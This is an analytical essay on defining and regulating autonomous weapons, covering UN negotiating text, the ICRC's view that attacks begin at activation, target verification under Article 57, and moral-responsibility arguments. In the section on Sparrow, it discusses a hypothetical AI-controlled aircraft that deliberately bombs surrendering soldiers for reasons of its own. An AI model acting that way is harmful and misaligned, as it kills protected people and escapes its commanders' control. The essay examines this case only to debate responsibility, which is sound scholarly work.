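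Brazil understood the exclusion in subparagraph A as a way to leave out fire-and-forget missiles. The argument was over how to describe groups of targets. In August the chair suggested "specific group of targets", to make clear that a vague group would not qualify. The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", because it feared that a "group" might mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. A weapon that chose for itself which tank to destroy would then fall outside the description.

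Pakistan made the same point, arguing that armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counts as specific, the exclusion overrides the sentence saying that setting target characteristics does not exclude a weapon, and the description covers very little. Pakistan gave the example of a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time, which it considered the central case that the talks were meant to address. It preferred to refer only to a "specific target or targets".

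The chair defended his word order by arguing that "group of specific targets" would treat every member as an individual target and make "group" redundant. For the ICRC, treating each member as an individual target would have been an advantage, because the law requires each attack to be directed at a specific military objective. The chair's wording better suits a commander who attacks a formation as a whole without examining every vehicle in it.

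### The understandings recorded by the chair

Before the report was adopted, In den Bosch read out how the group had understood paragraph 25. He began by saying that what a weapon can do matters and that its purpose or primary function is irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

China and India had wanted the definition to say "designed to". India distinguished this from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons that it said had caused disputes. That phrase allows states to argue that white phosphorus shells designed to produce smoke are not incendiary weapons, even though they burn people. Switzerland and Ireland feared a similar loophole for autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer could say its drone was designed for remote control and call its target-selecting mode an extra. Under the chair's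 understanding, having that mode is enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon.

He then explained the difference between a category and a group. If people set a category or class of targets and the weapon determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the weapon is covered. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. This explanation gave the ICRC and Pakistan most of what they had wanted to achieve with their proposed wording, although they did not get the wording itself.

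No delegation disputed the understandings when the chair read them out. Turkey, the only one to speak afterwards, said it regarded the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The text is non-binding, and so is the chair's statement about it, though future negotiators can use the statement as evidence of what the group meant. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down". Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and late changes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Judging by the chair's statement, however, paragraph 25 seems to have kept much of its breadth.

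### "This convoy" and "any tank in this valley"

Suppose an officer watching live video sees eleven military trucks leave a depot and sends a weapon to destroy the convoy. The officer has determined the specific group to attack, so the attack falls under the exclusion, even though the weapon's software determines which truck to hit first. Another officer sends the same weapon to destroy any tank in a valley. This officer has specified only a category of target, so the weapon counts as autonomous, even if the officer is fairly sure there are only three tanks there.

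If the weapon loses sight of the convoy for a while, the same question arises as with a drone whose marked tank disappears in smoke. If the software then looks for any truck on that road, it could hit a twelfth truck that joined later, perhaps a civilian one. The weapon would be searching for a category of target, even though the officer's order still referred to "this convoy".

The example also shows a tension between the exclusion and the chair's emphasis on capability. A weapon that can search a valley for any tank still has that capability when it attacks the convoy, so by capability alone it would count as autonomous in both cases. But the exclusion depends on what people determine for a particular attack. The two are consistent if capability settles which weapons the description can cover and the exclusion then removes particular uses of them. In den Bosch said the parts of the paragraph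 should be read together but did not explain this point.

Brazil raised a problem that arises even when people assign a weapon one specific target rather than a group. A loitering munition might search for that target for hours or days. The exclusion applies because people chose the target, but the circumstances may have changed completely by the time the weapon strikes. Brazil proposed also requiring the attackers to determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates.

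The amendment addresses a real danger, but it might cover too much, including ordinary homing missiles, because their crews do not determine every circumstance of the impact. A rule that a weapon stay active only briefly would address the danger more directly, but the understandings that In den Bosch recorded did not mention time.

### Comparison with the ICRC's definition

| | ICRC definition | UN description (June 2026 draft and the chair's understandings) |
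|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A weapon system | One or more weapons combined with integrated technological components |
| Lethality | Not mentioned | In the name, but a weapon that can be used without killing still counts |
| Functions | Select and engage | Identify, select and engage |
| Human role during these functions | No human intervention after activation | No intervention by a human operating the system |
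| Activation | A person activates the weapon | Not mentioned |
| Targets set in advance | A generalised target profile triggers the strike | People may set potential targets or their characteristics |
| What falls outside | Weapons whose user chooses the specific target | Attacks in which people determine the specific target or specific group |

The ICRC and UN definitions both cover the Harpy, the Phalanx in automatic mode and a drone sent to find any truck in an area. The UN version is more explicit about weapons whose parts are in different places. Russia insisted on covering a system whose sensors, command equipment and launcher are separate units. The United States disliked the phrase "functionally integrated" but wanted the definition to make clear that the functions belong to the system as a whole. The ICRC's definition can cover a dispersed system only under a broad reading of "weapon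 system".

Leaving out activation makes the UN version less clear about when the human has to be absent. The December draft ruled out intervention only while the weapon carried out its tasks, but the June draft dropped that reference and mentions only "a human operating the system". A literal reader could object that the soldier who launches a Harpy is operating it, and that the launch is an intervention. France avoided this reading by explaining that it understood the description to apply once a person had triggered or activated the weapon. Italy proposed saying "once activated" and "further human intervention", much as the ICRC does in its 2026 summary. Those words would settle the point more simply than a recorded explanation. But a description that doesn't mention activation can easily cover a weapon launched by other software.

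The UN description's phrase "operating the system" is also narrower than the ICRC's "human intervention". If a commander at headquarters approved each strike but did not operate the weapon, the opening words of the UN description would still cover it. The exclusion then removes that weapon from the description, because the commander is deciding upon the attack and has determined the specific target.

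How to treat mines remains unsettled, because China, like the United States, wants weapons that already have their own rules to be governed only by those rules. Under subparagraph C, states can still modify the description or exclude types of weapon. They can do so during the two more years of work on an instrument that they agreed in November 2026 to undertake, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports.

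## When the attack begins and what must be checked at activation

The UN description of autonomous weapons does not mention activation, but in the ICRC's account of existing law, people must assess the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make before they activate it. Sari argues that nobody can finish that assessment by then, because nobody yet knows what the weapon will hit.

### The argument for activation

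Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack without saying when one begins. The ICRC proposed an answer in October 2025, and its reasoning has five steps:

1. People must make the legal assessments, since states and armed groups can act only through human beings.
2. By definition, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation.
3. People must therefore make the assessments before they activate the weapon.
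4. Every strike is an act of violence, so every strike must comply with the rules on attacks.
5. Each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, it is therefore an attack, and that attack began when a human activated the weapon.

The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. It calls its answer "consistent with" the need for human assessment, a weaker claim than saying one follows from the other. The caution is justified, because the first three steps only establish when the assessments must be finished. Article 57 already binds people who are still planning an attack, so a commander might have to finish assessing a strike before launch even if the attack began hours later.

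Regardless of when the attack begins, the ICRC says users must assess at activation all possible strikes, whoever or whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. An officer about to launch a Harpy for nine hours would have to ask which enemy radars stand near houses, what else in the search area might give off a matching signal, and whether displaced families might camp beside a radar before evening.

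The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of troop carrier when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what other objects could trigger it.

The ICRC writes that users must "ensure" that every possible strike will be lawful, which is stricter than the wording of Additional Protocol I. According to Sari, the ICRC's drafts of that treaty proposed a duty to "ensure" that targets were properly identified as military objectives, but states found this unrealistic and agreed only to do everything feasible. The ICRC's reference to foreseeable changes softens its demand, but a commander who did everything feasible and still hit a civilian bus would have a better defence under the treaty than under the ICRC's wording.

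It is also unclear whether one person must foresee all of this. In a 2021 report on autonomous weapons and the law, SIPRI described two views from the UN talks. Some participants want a single commander to make the legal judgements, even if other people help to carry them out. Others accept that a chain of command may share the judgements, though critics fear this would let everyone avoid blame. Sharing works less well for foresight than for most tasks, because a danger may become visible only when somebody combines the signals specialist's knowledge with what the staff officer knows about the area.

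### Mine law as a precedent

The ICRC finds support in the law on mines. Under Amended Protocol II, laying a mine triggers several rules that usually apply to attacks, even though the mine may not explode for months. The comparison is natural because the soldier who lays a mine and the officer who launches a Harpy both have a last opportunity to consider a strike that will happen later without their involvement.

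But states may have written these rules either because they thought laying a mine was already an attack, or because general law did not establish this and they needed a special rule. The protocol also requires fencing and monitoring, so the duties continue after the mine is laid. The protocol is therefore better evidence that people have duties at activation than that they must complete them by then.

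Sari cites the lawyer Diego Mauri, who uses mines to argue the opposite. Mauri relies on Article 49 and on the treatment of mine-laying in the standard commentary on the treaty, and concludes that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target.

### An attack that begins at selection

According to Sari, SIPRI's report identifies three moments at which an attack by an autonomous weapon might begin: when someone activates the weapon and it starts comparing sensor data with its target profiles, when it identifies something as a potential target, or when it selects that target for a strike. The choice makes little difference for a gun that fires a second after its crew switches it on, but it could move the start of a Harpy's attack by nine hours.

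Dating the attack from when the weapon selects a target fits ordinary speech better than dating it from activation. If a crew leaves a Phalanx gun in automatic mode through a quiet night, nobody would say that it attacked anyone. The ICRC can agree, since it recognises an attack only where the weapon selects and engages something. But if the attack is still dated from activation, nobody can tell at that moment whether one has begun. If a missile arrives at dawn and the gun shoots it down, the attack started the previous evening, and if no missile arrives, there was no attack. Similarly, a sentry gun that kills someone in its sixth year of operation would have begun that attack when it was activated, at least five years earlier.

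The disadvantage of the later starting point is that there may be no person acting at that moment. The officer who launched the Harpy could be asleep when it finds a radar. The officer is still bound by the law, because the duties in Article 57 also apply to planning. But if the rules require a judgement about that particular radar, someone has to either wake the officer to make it or rely on the weapon for part of it.

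### Counting attacks

A weapon that strikes several times also raises the question of how many attacks it has made. Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that much of the dispute over autonomous weapons comes from different answers to this question. Many people say that a commander must make a legal assessment for each attack. If every shot is an attack, that requirement rules out autonomous weapons altogether, because no commander assesses each shot they fire. If everything the weapon does after one activation is a single attack, one assessment could cover many shots.

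The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates the problem of counting attacks with an example. At noon, a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, the same weapon fires six shots at four other tanks. That makes thirteen attacks if one counts shots, eight by targets and two by activations. Kwik prefers to group engagements that are close together in time and space, which gives five.

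By the ICRC's formula there were presumably eight attacks, four beginning at noon and four at three o'clock. The ICRC defines each attack narrowly but treats it as starting early, so a commander can assess several attacks at once before any of them has a known target. Kwik's method would instead affect how often the commander has a duty to verify targets or cancel the attack while the weapon is active.

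Whether strikes count as one attack or several also matters for proportionality, because grouping them could let the military value of one target outweigh civilian harm at another. The ICRC allows a commander to consider strikes together if they serve a common aim, such as destroying several radars in one air-defence system. The commander can then consider what destroying each radar contributes to the larger attack. But that attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and the commander must weigh unrelated strikes separately.

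### Targets whose legal status can change

Foreseeing every strike is hardest when the same person or object can be a lawful target at activation and protected a few minutes later. Soldiers become protected when they surrender, but there is no single agreed way to do so. The ICRC points out that even a white flag is ambiguous. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat it as a surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it and fire.

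A wounded soldier might lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help. The law protects the soldier in each case, and a soldier can gain this protection within seconds. The ICRC thinks an army that used large numbers of weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury might also break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

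Whether soldiers may attack a civilian can depend on the civilian's intent, which no sensor can detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the thief while it lasts. It is not direct participation if the thief only wants to make money, though the thief's movements could be the same in both cases. An officer who activates a weapon hours earlier cannot know who will come to the base or why.

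Objects change status too. A hotel may be a military objective while troops are sleeping in it, but not after they leave. A bridge may become a military objective because enemy forces are about to cross it, so its status depends on their intentions. The ICRC also compares two target profiles. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a type of military submarine, but trucks full of fleeing civilians could match a profile of utility trucks taken over by soldiers just as well as the soldiers' trucks do.

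From these cases the ICRC concludes that people should use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. Their military role does not usually depend on who is using them at the time, so an assessment made at activation is likely to remain true until the strike. Almost everything else is a civilian object that becomes a target only in particular circumstances. The ICRC considers people unsuitable as targets, whether they are soldiers or civilians, because whether they may be attacked also depends on circumstances.

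The conclusion is sound as a way to reduce risk, but a target's nature is not enough to establish that attacking it is lawful. A tank that friendly troops captured an hour ago still looks like an enemy tank. The law also requires that destroying an object offer a definite military advantage at the time, and the ICRC says only that these objects can be classified in advance "to some extent". Someone who knows that a target is a radar still may not know who is standing beside it.

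### Sari's objection

Sari accepts that commanders must do a great deal before activation, but denies that they can complete target verification by then. He divides this duty, which comes from Article 57, into four parts:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Judging how reliable** that information is.
- **Classifying the target in law**, by deciding whether it is a military objective that the attacker may strike.
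- **Confirming the particular object**, so that what the attacker strikes is what the attacker checked.

Article 57 refers to the objectives "to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the actual people or objects that force will hit. A person can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a screen is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

He finds the same approach in court decisions. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the commander Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. An assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeal judges asked who had been the target in each incident and refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

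Military practice also supports him. Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting a target on an approved list does not complete verification, because the target's status may change before the attack. Sari regards verification under NATO's procedure for planned strikes as complete only when the unit has identified the actual object just before firing.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon has no particular object to confirm at that point. Sari therefore concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation, and that some of the other duties in Article 57 depend on it. Nobody can fully compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage of destroying a target before knowing which target it is and what surrounds it. If the weapon can select from several targets, nobody can know in advance which attack would endanger civilians least.

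He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send what it detects to people who then assess proportionality, though this would slow it down. It could make that assessment itself, but he considers current AI incapable of the judgement. Or engineers could program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. That requires less of the software but severely limits the weapon's usefulness, and in many places it would be hard to avoid every risk to civilian objects.

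### How two weapons divide the work

To show what people do and what the weapon does, Sari compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael that can recognise types of target in camera images. In its standard use, the crew assigns a particular target to each munition. Sari also imagines a more autonomous use, in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

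| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's more autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library, and the weapon detects signals | People prepare the target profiles, and the weapon scans the area |
| Judging reliability | People set the required certainty, and the weapon compares each signal with the library | People set the required certainty, and the weapon compares visual features it has learned |
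| Legal classification | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software later changes its own profiles |
| Confirming the particular object | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks the targets and tracks the one it will strike |

The Harpy's target profile describes the radar emissions that make an object a hostile air-defence radar, so Sari says that no separate judgement about the object's identity remains once the Harpy has matched a signal. The Harpy also strikes as soon as it has confirmed the target, which leaves little time for the facts to change.

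The other weapon relies on visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. A long barrel and tracks may usually indicate a self-propelled gun, but an object can have both without being one. Time passes between detection and impact, so the weapon has to keep following the right object. Sari warns that if the weapon also adjusts its own profiles or its threshold of certainty, it becomes less clear whether it is applying a person's legal classification or making a new one.

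### Supervision and the duty to cancel

The ICRC's claim that people can make their assessments only before activation is too broad. The ICRC itself says that almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor. Under its definition, the weapon does not need a person to approve its strikes, but a person may still be able to assess them. An operator who watches an activated drone approach a truck, notices a red cross on the roof and stops the drone has made a legal assessment after activation.

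Despite this objection, commanders cannot rely on a later human assessment unless someone will have enough information and time to make it. The crew of a Harpy that sends back no pictures lacks the information, and the crew of a Phalanx may have only seconds. For such weapons, activation is the last reliable opportunity to make the assessment. People must still make an assessment before activating a well-supervised weapon, but it need not be the final one.

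The law also requires people to keep checking, since Article 57 obliges them to call off or suspend an attack, where feasible, once they learn that the target is protected or that civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC says that they should keep collecting information during the attack where feasible, and that instructions given in advance are not enough precaution on their own. This appears to conflict with its statement that assessments can only be made before activation, but the two positions are compatible if activation is the deadline for deciding to start the attack and supervision lets people change their minds later.

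If the attack begins at activation, the practical advantage is that the Harpy's whole flight is part of an attack that people may have to call off. An officer who learns in the fifth hour that a clinic has opened beside a radar cannot then argue that the attack has not begun. Someone who thinks the attack begins later could reach the same result, because people can also cancel an attack before it begins.

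The ICRC holds that the duty to take precautions can rule out a weapon that leaves no chance to intervene, if a feasible alternative would allow intervention. The alternative may be another autonomous weapon that people can deactivate quickly. On this view, an armed force cannot always escape the duty to cancel an attack by buying weapons that nobody can recall, even though cancelling would never be feasible with them.

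People must still take precautions when a weapon has automatic safeguards. The ICRC says that such features do not by themselves fulfil that duty. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, according to the manufacturer's description that Sari cites. This may prevent some mistakes, but it would not stop the attack if a school bus stopped next to a radar that was still transmitting.

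### Whether a machine can do part of a person's duty

The claim that people must make all the legal assessments is the most disputed step in the argument. SIPRI found three positions among states and experts. Some believe that only humans can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Others care mainly about reducing unlawful harm and think machine processes could in theory carry out some of the obligations if they did so well enough. A middle group holds that humans alone are responsible, but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where this would reduce harm.

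States agreed in the guiding principles they adopted in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. SIPRI points out that this rule concerns who is responsible and leaves open how far that person may rely on a machine to do the work.

The ICRC's 2026 summary says that determinations of lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes", but the body of the paper allows machines to carry out "certain technical tasks" while people judge whether those processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. This puts the ICRC closer to the middle position than its summary suggests. Sari replies that the technical and legal tasks are hard to separate. When a weapon checks whether a signal matches its library to a required level of confidence, it is gathering information and assessing how reliable that information is, which are both parts of verification.

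He also argues that Article 57 specifies who bears the duty, but not which instruments they may use to fulfil it. A machine that holds fire when its confidence is too low can implement the rule that people and objects are presumed civilian in case of doubt. He adds that the French version of the treaty, which refers to "ceux qui" plan or decide, is not limited to natural persons. This is weak support, because those words would normally refer to people in this context too. His better argument is that attackers have always used instruments to identify targets, and nobody thinks a crew breaks the law by relying on a good radar.

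Sari therefore presents the ICRC with a dilemma. If people must make every legal assessment, and nobody can complete verification at activation, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept this conclusion, but the ICRC would permit some of these weapons under strict limits. Its alternative is to admit that a machine may carry out part of the assessment.

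### How the ICRC could answer

The ICRC could escape the dilemma by distinguishing a legal judgement from the measurement that applies it. Suppose an officer knows that, for the next two hours, only enemy air-defence radars can produce a certain signal in an empty stretch of desert. The officer can judge at activation that every object the weapon could strike there in that time is a lawful target. The Harpy must still find a particular radar, but this requires only measurement, because the officer has already made the legal judgement.

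This reply fits the ICRC's demand that users consider all possible strikes, though the ICRC has not put it in these terms. Sari's own account of the Harpy supports the reply, since he says the weapon directly applies the operator's classification. The reply also explains why the ICRC wants such narrow conditions. The officer's judgement covers every strike only if the possible targets are legally alike and nothing important is likely to change, so an officer could not honestly make that judgement about trucks in a city.

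Sari could answer that the officer has verified only a class of objects, when the treaty requires verification of the object that the weapon strikes. The tribunal's refusal to judge attacks by zone supports this answer. But that case differs from the desert example, because a zone with soldiers in it can also contain civilians, while the officer has evidence that nothing else in the desert can match the profile. If that evidence is good, a further human check of each radar would add little protection. Confirming the particular radar would still be part of verification, though, and the ICRC would have to accept delegating at least that step to the weapon.

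The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Both hold that people remain bound by the law when they use autonomous weapons and that commanders should keep their information up to date. A weapon that breaks off its attack whenever it detects civilians, which is one of Sari's options, would also strike in much the same places as one that people use only where no civilians are present.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about more capable software in more complicated places. Sari would allow a machine to carry out all four parts of verification if it could meet the legal standard for people and if the military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. Where people could feasibly verify the target more reliably, he thinks the law would generally require them to do so. The ICRC doubts that any generalised target profile can capture the context that determines the status of a person or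 a requisitioned truck. Better sensors would reduce that doubt, but an officer activating the weapon still could not know from them what a stranger will intend six hours later.

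## Whether activation is enough for moral responsibility

An officer can do everything the law requires before launching a Harpy, and five hours later the weapon can kill three soldiers operating a radar. The officer helped cause their deaths. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the launch also makes the officer morally responsible for those deaths in the same way as someone who aimed at the soldiers and fired.

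### The ICRC's ethics report

The ICRC's 2018 report on ethics came out of a round table that included Robert Sparrow, a Monash University philosopher who wrote one of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons. The ICRC fears that people will lose their agency, the capacity to act on their own intentions, if a machine process in effect replaces their decision to use force. It also fears that moral responsibility for the decision will become too diffuse, and that killing people this way violates their dignity. In its view, these concerns apply to simple weapons as well as sophisticated ones, and even to lawful strikes.

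The report connects the moral arguments to the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899. Under this clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience still protect people whom no treaty rule covers. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or only an ethical guideline, so these arguments have to be judged largely on their own merits.

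The ICRC says it is not enough for moral responsibility that "humans have developed, deployed and activated the weapon system". There must also be a "sufficiently direct and close" connection between the user's reasons for activating the weapon in those circumstances and the consequences of the attack. The ICRC does not specify how close the connection must be, and it accepts that some autonomous weapons might meet this requirement.

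One of the ICRC's reasons is that explaining a death is different from justifying it. If a soldier's family asks why he died, an investigator can answer that his vehicle matched the target profile. That explains the strike, but it isn't anyone's reason for killing him in those circumstances. The ICRC accepts that a court could still hold the officer who activated the weapon legally responsible, at least to some extent.

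"Responsible" can therefore mean that someone deserves blame if a killing turns out to be wrong, or that they made a decision to kill that they can defend. Activating the weapon is much more likely to be enough for the first kind of responsibility than for the second.

### The agency argument

The ICRC reports that many people think humans must not delegate decisions to kill. Their argument against relying on activation can be set out in four steps:

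1. A killing in war is acceptable only if it follows from a human decision about that killing.
2. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon decides only that it may strike a certain type of target, in a certain area and for a certain time.
3. A decision about a type of target is not a decision about each person who dies when the weapon strikes one.
4. Activation is therefore not enough to make these killings acceptable.

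The usual objection to the first premise is that artillery crews do not choose individuals either. A crew that shells a wood fires at coordinates an observer has sent and may never learn whom it killed. If the premise is true, much of the killing in modern wars was wrong, however just the cause and however much care was taken.

A pacifist could accept that conclusion. Anyone else has to weaken the premise, perhaps by requiring only a decision to attack a known place at a known time. The gun crew meets this requirement, but the officer who launches a Harpy does not. A known place and time seem to matter because they let the crew find out, before firing, what the attack will probably do. If so, the underlying requirement is knowledge of the attack's likely effects, and an officer may know a great deal about what an autonomous weapon will do in an empty valley over the next ten minutes.

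Minelayers are a less useful example for the objector. They don't choose their victims, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC suggests that laying a mine could be seen as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill. An opponent of autonomous weapons can agree that mines and autonomous weapons are alike and condemn both. But the comparison doesn't prove the first premise, because there are other reasons to object to anti-personnel mines, which stay active for years and cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

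The second premise is true of most uses of these weapons, but it is less clearly true when an officer has good evidence that only one object in the area can match the target profile.

The third premise is right about justification but would be wrong if applied to blame. Someone who poisons a village well is guilty of murdering everyone who drinks from it, even with none of them in mind, because a general intention is enough for guilt. It is harder to justify a killing this way, because shooting a soldier requires a reason that applies to him when he is shot, for instance that he is still fighting and has not surrendered. An officer who decided hours ago to attack soldiers or vehicles of a certain type can only presume that this reason still applies. That presumption may be very good, in which case the agency argument has little force against the attack.

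### Sparrow's responsibility argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try. His argument runs roughly as follows:

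1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous machine would do.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, because the machine chose its own targets and the commander's orders did not determine its choice.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
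5. There is nobody else, so armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that somebody accept responsibility for killing him, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what their reasons were. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically kill without anyone being to blame.

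Sparrow would blame negligent programmers. But if they warned the army about the machine's limits, or if the machine learned from experience after it left them, he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. He also argues that the machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

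The third premise concerns activation. Sparrow considers the answer armies already give, which is that the commander knew the weapon might go wrong and accepted the risk, as a gunner accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this treats a machine that chooses targets as if it were merely an inaccurate gun. He prefers to compare such machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully to blame for them.

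Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it, such as by handing a learner the car keys and staying at home. They conclude that a commander who deploys a nearly autonomous machine is responsible for its unjust killings too.

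This reply about blame is convincing if the commander did wrong by deploying the machine, as Kony plainly did. But suppose an officer launches a thoroughly tested weapon in a suitable place, and it kills a farmer anyway. Simpson and Müller compare such a case to the collapse of a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the reliability that morality or the law requires of it once costs are weighed against dangers. Somebody is to blame if the bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses in the kind of flood expected once in 300 years, because the resources needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere.

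They apply the same reasoning to weapons. If the required reliability is less than perfect, it could be permissible to use a machine that attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths. So they reject Sparrow's gap but openly accept this one. They also distinguish blame from responsibility. A company that sells an anti-malarial drug knowing that a few patients will hallucinate may owe those patients compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug. An officer who reasonably activates a weapon that then kills a farmer is likewise responsible for imposing the risk but not guilty of murder.

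Whether that is acceptable to the people at risk depends on how the risk is distributed. Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, for 40 expected deaths. One policy removes the danger for half of them and reduces it to 1 in a million for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could work like this, removing the danger for the soldiers they replace and reducing it for the enemy's civilians. They require that these civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that the risk be as low as technologically feasible.

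The comparison is fair only if the two armies would fight roughly the same war. An army that no longer risks its own soldiers might attack more often, which could put civilians in more danger overall even if each attack were safer. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war, and they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

Robillard disputes a different part of Sparrow's argument. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he denies that these weapons are morally problematic in principle. On this view, the machine only carries out decisions that people made earlier. The third premise is then false, because the machine has not chosen anything that could relieve the commander of responsibility.

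Robillard's point fits the ICRC's refusal to say that autonomous weapons make decisions, and it describes a Harpy comparing signals with a library well. It explains less about software that has learned its target profile from thousands of hours of footage. People decided to train and deploy the software, but perhaps none of them decided that a vehicle with certain shadows on its roof should count as a tank. Robillard's point shows that only people can be responsible for such a mistake, but an investigator would still have to find out which of them could have foreseen it.

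Even if Sparrow's argument is sound, it does not apply to most of the weapons in the ICRC's definition, because it concerns machines that act for reasons of their own. He writes that existing autonomous weapons remain comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so in 2007 he did not object to blaming the officer who launches one. But he also says that nobody takes responsibility for who is killed by anti-personnel mines. This is hard to reconcile with his view of existing autonomous weapons, since nobody decides which radar crew a Harpy will kill either.

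### The discretion argument

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) find both sides of the usual debate about autonomous weapons unsatisfying. One side would accept the weapons if they produced good results, while the other would reject them even then. Lieblich and Benvenisti instead draw on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. For example, an official deciding housing applications has to consider each one and may not decide in advance to refuse everyone from a certain district.

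Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented the argument to the UN talks. He thinks that modern war often resembles government more than a contest between equals, because a powerful state is using force among people whom no effective government protects. That state therefore owes them some of the consideration that officials owe citizens. He notes that European data-protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that computers alone had made, and he doubts that states may impose on foreigners what they refuse to impose on their own citizens. The argument has five steps:

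1. Anyone who uses force against others on behalf of a state must consider each case, up to the last moment before acting.
2. After activation no person does this, and the machine cannot, because its program fixes its responses and it cannot reflect on its own reasoning.
3. Activating an autonomous weapon therefore ties the decision-maker's hands in advance.
4. Killing on the basis of a decision fixed in advance is arbitrary, even if it turns out well.
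5. People must therefore make the final decision to strike whenever lives are at stake.

The first premise may not extend to enemy soldiers, whom the law generally allows an army to kill because they are soldiers. Lieblich answers that the moral reason for allowing this is that soldiers pose a threat. If so, someone has to be able to notice when a particular soldier doesn't pose one.

One possible objection to the second premise is that the commander exercises discretion for the whole mission. Lieblich replies that commanders who cannot foresee how the weapon will behave have not really considered what it will do, while a weapon whose behaviour they can foresee exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. He also rejects the idea of a weapon that stops whenever a situation becomes too complex for it, because recognising complexity itself requires discretion.

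The second half of the dilemma does not account for simple weapons in uncluttered settings. A gun that defends a ship on the open sea has to recognize little more than an approaching missile. Lieblich considers such settings too rare in modern conflict to matter, but existing autonomous weapons have mostly operated in them. Wood (2025) similarly argues that the legal principle of distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban.

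Rules of engagement are a serious problem for the fourth premise. A commander who tells soldiers that they may fire on any vehicle that drives through a roadblock has also decided in advance about a type of case. Orders go further, since on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account they are meant to make the recipient stop weighing the reasons for and against. If every decision fixed in advance were arbitrary, no army could operate.

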